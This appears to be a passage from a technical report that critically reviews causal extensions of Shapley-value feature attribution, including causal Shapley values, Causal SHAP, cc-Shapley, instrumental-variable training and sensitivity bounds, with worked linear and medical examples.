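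| Structure | Example of first and second input | Indirect effect of first input | Direct effect of second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: the first causes the second | season, temperature | 1 | 2 |
| Fork: the second causes the first | temperature, season | 0 | 3 |
| Confounder: something unrecorded causes both | obesity, sleep apnoea | 0 | 3 |

In the chain, setting the first input before the second raises the expected output to 2, and the second then adds 1. In the reverse order, the second input adds 3 and the first adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives the first input 1 and the second 2. In the other two structures, setting the first input does not change the second, so the first gets no credit. Marginal SHAP gives 0 and 3 in all three rows, and conditional SHAP gives 1 and 2 in all three.

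Heskes and colleagues ask the user for a causal order of groups of inputs, not a complete graph. For each group, the user also specifies whether the correlations come from a common cause or from mutual influence. Heskes and colleagues then estimate the rest from the training data, assuming a normal distribution.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate causal Shapley values with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Marginal SHAP explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, and the explanations differed because 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. This result is sensible, but there is no true attribution to compare it with, and they leave it to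 user studies to test whether such explanations meet people's needs.

They also tested a variant that counts only orders in which causes come before effects. In the chain above, it would assign 2 to the first input and 1 to the second. The variant can be unstable. For example, if a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is 1, each input gets −0.25 when both are 0. If the user adds an arrow of zero strength from the first to the second, the variant gives them 0 and −0.5, although the data and the model haven't changed. Ordinary causal Shapley values stay at −0.25.

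The confounder in the table influences only the inputs. But when an omitted driver also affects the outcome, training has already built its effect into the model. In the linear example from the theory sections, where $Y=2X+3Z+\text{noise}$ and $Z$ is unrecorded, the model has a slope of 3.5 when the correlation between $X$ and $Z$ is 0.5. The causal Shapley value and the marginal SHAP value of $X$ at $X=1$ are then both 3.5.

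### Estimating the graph from data

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the causal graph instead of requiring the user to supply one. It first runs the PC algorithm, which starts with a line between every pair of variables. The algorithm removes a line if the two variables are independent given some set of other variables, then determines the direction of as many of the remaining lines as it can. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow by regression.

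The method fills in hidden inputs according to this graph. It then multiplies each input's attribution by that input's share of the total causal strength, and rescales the results to add up to the model's output minus its average output.

Ng and colleagues chose the PC algorithm on the assumption that no hidden variables influence the data, so the estimation does not allow for hidden common causes. They leave an algorithm that can handle hidden variables to future work. In the linear example, PC would find that $X$ and $Y$ are correlated and keep the line between them. If that line were read as an arrow from $X$ to $Y$, its strength would be 3.5, and a causal graph would now show $Z$'s credit as an effect of $X$.

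The weighting is also questionable when every driver is recorded. Suppose the outcome is $2a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent inputs that average 0, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. SHAP correctly attributes 2 to $a$ and 1 to $b$. Causal SHAP multiplies these by 2/3 and 1/3 and rescales, which gives 2.4 and 0.6, because it counts the strength of each effect twice. If $b$ were −4, the weighted attributions would sum to zero, and the rescaling would divide by that sum.

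In the first simulation by Ng and colleagues, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and both increase coffee drinking, which has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a value of exactly 0, while two standard versions of SHAP gave it 1.82 and 1.95. Ng and colleagues treated the SHAP values of a model without coffee as the correct values.

| Input | Taken as true | Causal SHAP | SHAP with inputs treated as independent |
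|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.95 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Coffee | not included | 0.00 | 1.82 |

The paper labels its errors for this simulation as root mean squared errors, but they are sums of squared errors. The correct root mean squared errors are about 0.09 for Causal SHAP and 0.90 for the version in the last column, so the ranking is unchanged. The zero for coffee correctly reflects its effect on cancer risk but may misstate its effect on the model's prediction. A model trained with coffee as an input may well use it, in which case changing the recorded intake would change the prediction.

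In a second, harder simulation, diet and sleep affect cardiovascular risk only through body mass index. The benchmark attribution for sleep was 3.64. Causal SHAP gave 2.24, and another method, Shapley Flow, came closer with 3.93. For diet, the benchmark was 0.55, and Causal SHAP gave 0.24 while Shapley Flow gave 2.40. Causal SHAP had the smallest error over the two inputs combined.

Results on two medical data sets provide little evidence for Causal SHAP. Ng and colleagues added inputs to a model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted at each step. Causal SHAP beat the next-best method by 0.0005 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.0008 for colorectal cancer, while the standard deviations between runs were about 0.02. A method can also do well on this test by ranking predictive inputs highly, and a proxy for an omitted driver can predict well without having any effect of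 its own.

### Collider bias

A recorded variable can look protective even when no driver is missing. In the main example of *cc-Shapley*, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose level is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and is independent of breakfast.

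Suppose a patient's glucose level is 135. If the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate at breakfast, the average level without diabetes would be 109, and the probability of diabetes is 66%. If the patient ate 85 units, the average would be 119, and the probability is only 3%, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the high reading. Shapley values computed from these probabilities therefore give a large breakfast negative credit, as if it protected against diabetes.

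Glucose is a collider here, meaning a variable with two causes. Learning its value makes those causes informative about each other, even if they were independent before. Researchers call this association collider bias.

The proposed remedy treats the input being explained differently from the other inputs, which serve as context. Its own value is observed, but the context is set by intervention:

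$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)].$$

A cc-Shapley value averages this quantity over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose level by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gives no information about diabetes and gets a credit of 0. Glucose keeps its credit, including the part that comes from knowing what the patient ate. However, completeness no longer holds in general.

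The paper also applies causal Shapley values to this example, and breakfast still gets negative credit. These values describe the trained model, which returns a lower risk when someone enters a larger breakfast for the same glucose level. The negative credit is therefore defensible as an explanation of the model's output, but it would be absurd as dietary advice.

A larger simulation used 3,000 random linear models with eight inputs to measure how the importance of one input changed when a second was added as context. Where the second was mostly a collider, observing it usually changed the first input's importance greatly, but setting it by intervention did not change it. In another simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and the new values restored its positive association.

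*cc-Shapley* includes a test on real measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph is known from earlier research. A model predicts the amount of one protein, PKA, from the others. On its own, PKC has a slight positive association with PKA. Ordinary Shapley values gave PKC mixed or negative relevance, while cc-Shapley values kept it slightly positive. This fits the theory, but the test again relies on the association between a single variable and the outcome as its benchmark, and that association may itself be spurious.

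The method assumes a known graph without hidden confounders, and an unrecorded driver could violate that assumption. By design, the method also counts non-causal associations between the explained input and the outcome. Otherwise, glucose would get no credit, because it is an effect of diabetes. In the linear example, $X$ would again receive 3.5.

### The cost of requiring a graph

Cickovic and Serafino, whose simulations for the Bank of England's blog are discussed earlier in this report, object that causal graphs are rarely available and that methods based on them scale poorly. The papers largely concede the first point. Heskes and colleagues call access to a fully specified causal model "hardly realistic", and *cc-Shapley* notes that finding a valid graph often requires expert knowledge.

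The second objection applies to some methods more than others. As defined, cc-Shapley values require fitting two models for each pair of input and context. That is 2,048 fits for eight inputs and about 21 million for 20, although many could be shared. Causal Shapley values take about as much computation as conditional SHAP. For the bowel data, with 31 inputs, Ng and colleagues needed less than two seconds to estimate the graph and its strengths and about six minutes to compute the attributions.

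Using feature attributions to predict the real-world effect of changing an input requires causal assumptions, even if the analyst doesn't draw a causal graph. Heskes and colleagues prove that causal Shapley values equal marginal SHAP values if all correlations between inputs come from common causes, and conditional SHAP values if they all come from mutual influence. An analyst who uses marginal SHAP to make such a prediction has therefore assumed that no input affects another. Because she hasn't written that assumption down, a colleague who knows the subject will find it harder to object. An analyst who only wants to know how the model responds to the numbers entered doesn't need a causal graph.

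### Instrumental variables

Sun and colleagues, whose ability and income example appeared in the theory sections, do try to remove the credit that a recorded input receives for an unrecorded driver's effect. Their method needs an instrumental variable, or instrument, a recorded variable that is correlated with the input (relevance), is uncorrelated with the unrecorded driver (exogeneity), and influences the outcome only through the input (the exclusion restriction).

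A lottery would be a good instrument. Suppose winning a lottery in the linear example raises $X$ by 0.4 and affects nothing else directly. Winners and losers have the same average $Z$, so the winners' outcomes are 0.8 higher on average. Dividing 0.8 by 0.4 gives 2, the true effect of $X$, even though no one measured $Z$.

Sun and colleagues extend this idea to flexible models by training in two stages. First, one model learns how the affected input $\tilde x$ is distributed, given the instrument $\psi$ and the other inputs $x$. They call this estimated distribution $\hat M$. They then train the model to be explained by minimising

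$$\sum_t\Bigl(y_t-\int f(\tilde x,x_t)\,d\hat M(\tilde x\mid x_t,\psi_t)\Bigr)^2.$$

The integral averages the output over the likely values of the affected input, so this stage does not use the person's actual education, which carries information about ability. If the conditions hold and the data are rich enough, $f$ approaches the true joint effect of the recorded inputs plus a constant. Analysts then compute attributions with SHAP or Integrated Gradients as usual, and the constant cancels.

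The resulting model predicts less accurately because it no longer uses $X$ as a proxy for $Z$. In the linear example, its average squared error is 9 plus the noise variance, compared with 6.75 plus the noise variance for ordinary training. The model suits the aim of Sun and colleagues, which is to explain the outcome rather than a particular model's output. But if a bank uses the more accurate model to make decisions, attributions from the less accurate one do not explain those decisions. $Z$ still receives no attribution, and its effect moves from the attribution of $X$ to the model's error.

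In two simulations designed so that the instrument meets all three conditions, the method considerably reduced attribution errors with neural networks. With XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, it did worse than ordinary training when the hidden driver was weak, because estimating the input from the instrument adds errors.

For the wage records from the theory sections, the instrument for the worker's education was the mother's years of schooling. The benchmark was again the model with the two ability scores, but those scores may partly reflect schooling.

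| Method | Error with ordinary training | Error with the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 55% to 57% | 15% to 18% |
| Integrated Gradients | 47% to 58% | 14% to 18% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 67%, but its table implies reductions of 67% to 75%, so 67% is the smallest improvement. However, the measure is lenient. It averages the absolute size of education's attribution relative to earnings over all workers before comparing the result with the benchmark, so overestimates for some workers can offset underestimates for others.

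### Whether parental education is a valid instrument

Mothers' education clearly meets the first condition, since its correlation with the worker's schooling is 0.34. Its exogeneity is doubtful because it also correlates with the worker's IQ score (0.226) and the score for knowledge of the world of work (0.195). Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the instrument is "not perfectly ideal" but consider it valid because it correlates more strongly with schooling than with these scores.

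An instrument can correlate more strongly with schooling than with ability and still increase the error. In a linear model with only these variables, and with IQ standing for ability, the error of the instrumental estimate is proportional to the instrument's correlation with IQ divided by its correlation with schooling, which is 0.226/0.34, or about 0.66. The error of an ordinary regression is proportional to the correlation between schooling and ability, so the instrument reduces the error only if that correlation is above 0.66.

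Mothers' education would not violate exogeneity if it raised their children's IQ scores only by keeping the children in school longer. In the same linear model, however, one standard deviation of schooling would then have to raise IQ scores by about 0.66 standard deviations, which seems unlikely.

The exclusion restriction is also questionable, because educated mothers may have money or contacts that help their children find well-paid work, whatever schooling the children have. The income example therefore illustrates the method well but is a weak test of whether it recovers the effect of education.

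Sun and colleagues also used census data with quarter of birth as the instrument. American pupils born late in the year could start school younger, so those who left at the minimum age had spent more time in school. Quarter of birth is more plausibly unrelated to ability, but it hardly affects years of schooling. Among people born in the 1920s, those born in the first quarter averaged 11.39 years of education and those born in the last averaged 11.57.

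Because this difference is so small, slight violations matter. If people born in the last quarter earned 1% more for some other reason, the estimated return to a year of schooling would be too high by 1%/0.18, or about 5.6 percentage points. Using the instrument lowered the average attribution of an extra year, relative to earnings, from 0.0218 to 0.0206. This 6% fall is far smaller than the correction in the other wage data, and it can't be checked against ability because the census doesn't measure it.

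### Bounding the bias

When analysts cannot find a valid instrument, they can use sensitivity analysis to work out how large the bias could be. They assume a limit on the strength of the missing driver and calculate a range for the effect instead of a corrected value.

For a linear regression on one input, two quantities describe that strength. One is the share of the variation in $X$ that $Z$ accounts for, $R_X^2$. The other, $R_Y^2$, is the share of the variation in $Y$ left over after using $X$ that $Z$ accounts for. The size of the bias in the slope is then

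$$|\text{bias}|=\sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2\,R_X^2}{1-R_X^2}}\;\frac{\text{sd}(Y\text{ given }X)}{\text{sd}(X)}.$$

In the linear example, suppose the noise variance is 2.25, so the leftover variance is 6.75 + 2.25 = 9 and its standard deviation is 3. The fitted slope is 3.5. An analyst who believes that a missing driver accounts for at most 25% of the variation in $X$ and 75% of the leftover variation in $Y$ gets a maximum bias of

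$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{0.75}}\times3=1.5.$$

The effect of $X$ is then between 2 and 5. The true effect of 2 is at the edge of this range because the limits she assumed exactly match the strength of $Z$. If she had assumed at most 10% and 25%, the maximum bias would have been 0.5, and the range would have been 3 to 4, which excludes the true effect.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how strong a missing driver would have to be to explain away the whole slope. Even a driver that accounted for all of the leftover variation in $Y$ would need to account for 58% of the variation in $X$. People who know the subject can discuss whether such a driver is plausible even if they can't measure it, but they may still be wrong, and they couldn't tell from the recorded data.

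### Experiments in the world

A randomized experiment removes the bias from a missing driver, however strong that driver is. If researchers assign $X$ at random, it is independent of $Z$ and of every other driver that existed beforehand, known or unknown. Suppose they set $X$ to 1 for 1,000 people and to 0 for another 1,000. The difference in average outcome estimates the true effect of 2, with a standard error of 0.15. Recording $Z$ and adjusting for it would lower the standard error to about 0.07. Not knowing $Z$ therefore makes the estimate less precise, but it does not attribute $Z$'s effect to $X$. This is why Dillon and colleagues recommend random discounts in their subscription example.

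An experiment has a narrower scope than an attribution chart. It gives the average effect of the input that the researchers varied, but does not divide one customer's outcome among all the drivers or identify the unrecorded ones. Researchers also cannot assign many inputs, such as age or innate ability, and would find it hard to justify randomly assigning others, such as years of schooling.

### When the effects change

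All the graph-based methods described here apply one causal structure to the whole data set. *cc-Shapley* explicitly requires each variable to have a fixed meaning throughout, and the instrumental method likewise learns a single function for all cases. These methods can therefore give wrong attributions when the data mix periods in which the drivers act differently. Suppose the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 2 in the first half of the data and −2 in the second, with no other drivers. The overall correlation between them is zero, so a version of Causal SHAP that tests for correlation would delete the line between $X$ and $Y$ and give $X$ no credit in either period.

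Analysts can avoid this by repeating the analysis on data from the new period alone. The table shows the results they would get for the linear example, assuming a valid instrument and the same sensitivity analysis limits as before (25% and 75%).

| Situation | Causal Shapley, Causal SHAP or cc-Shapley, at X = 1 | Instrument or experiment | Sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of X is 2, correlation with Z is 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 to 5 |
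| Correlation falls to 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| Effect of X falls to 1, correlation stays at 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 to 4 |

In the second row, the graph-based attributions fall by 1.5 although the effect of $X$ has not changed. In the third, they correctly fall by 1, but they start from the wrong value. Only an instrument or an experiment can distinguish a change in the effect of $X$ from a change in what $X$ stands for, and both need outcomes measured after the change. In the third row, a lottery that ended before the change, or an experiment from the year before, would still give the old estimate of 2.
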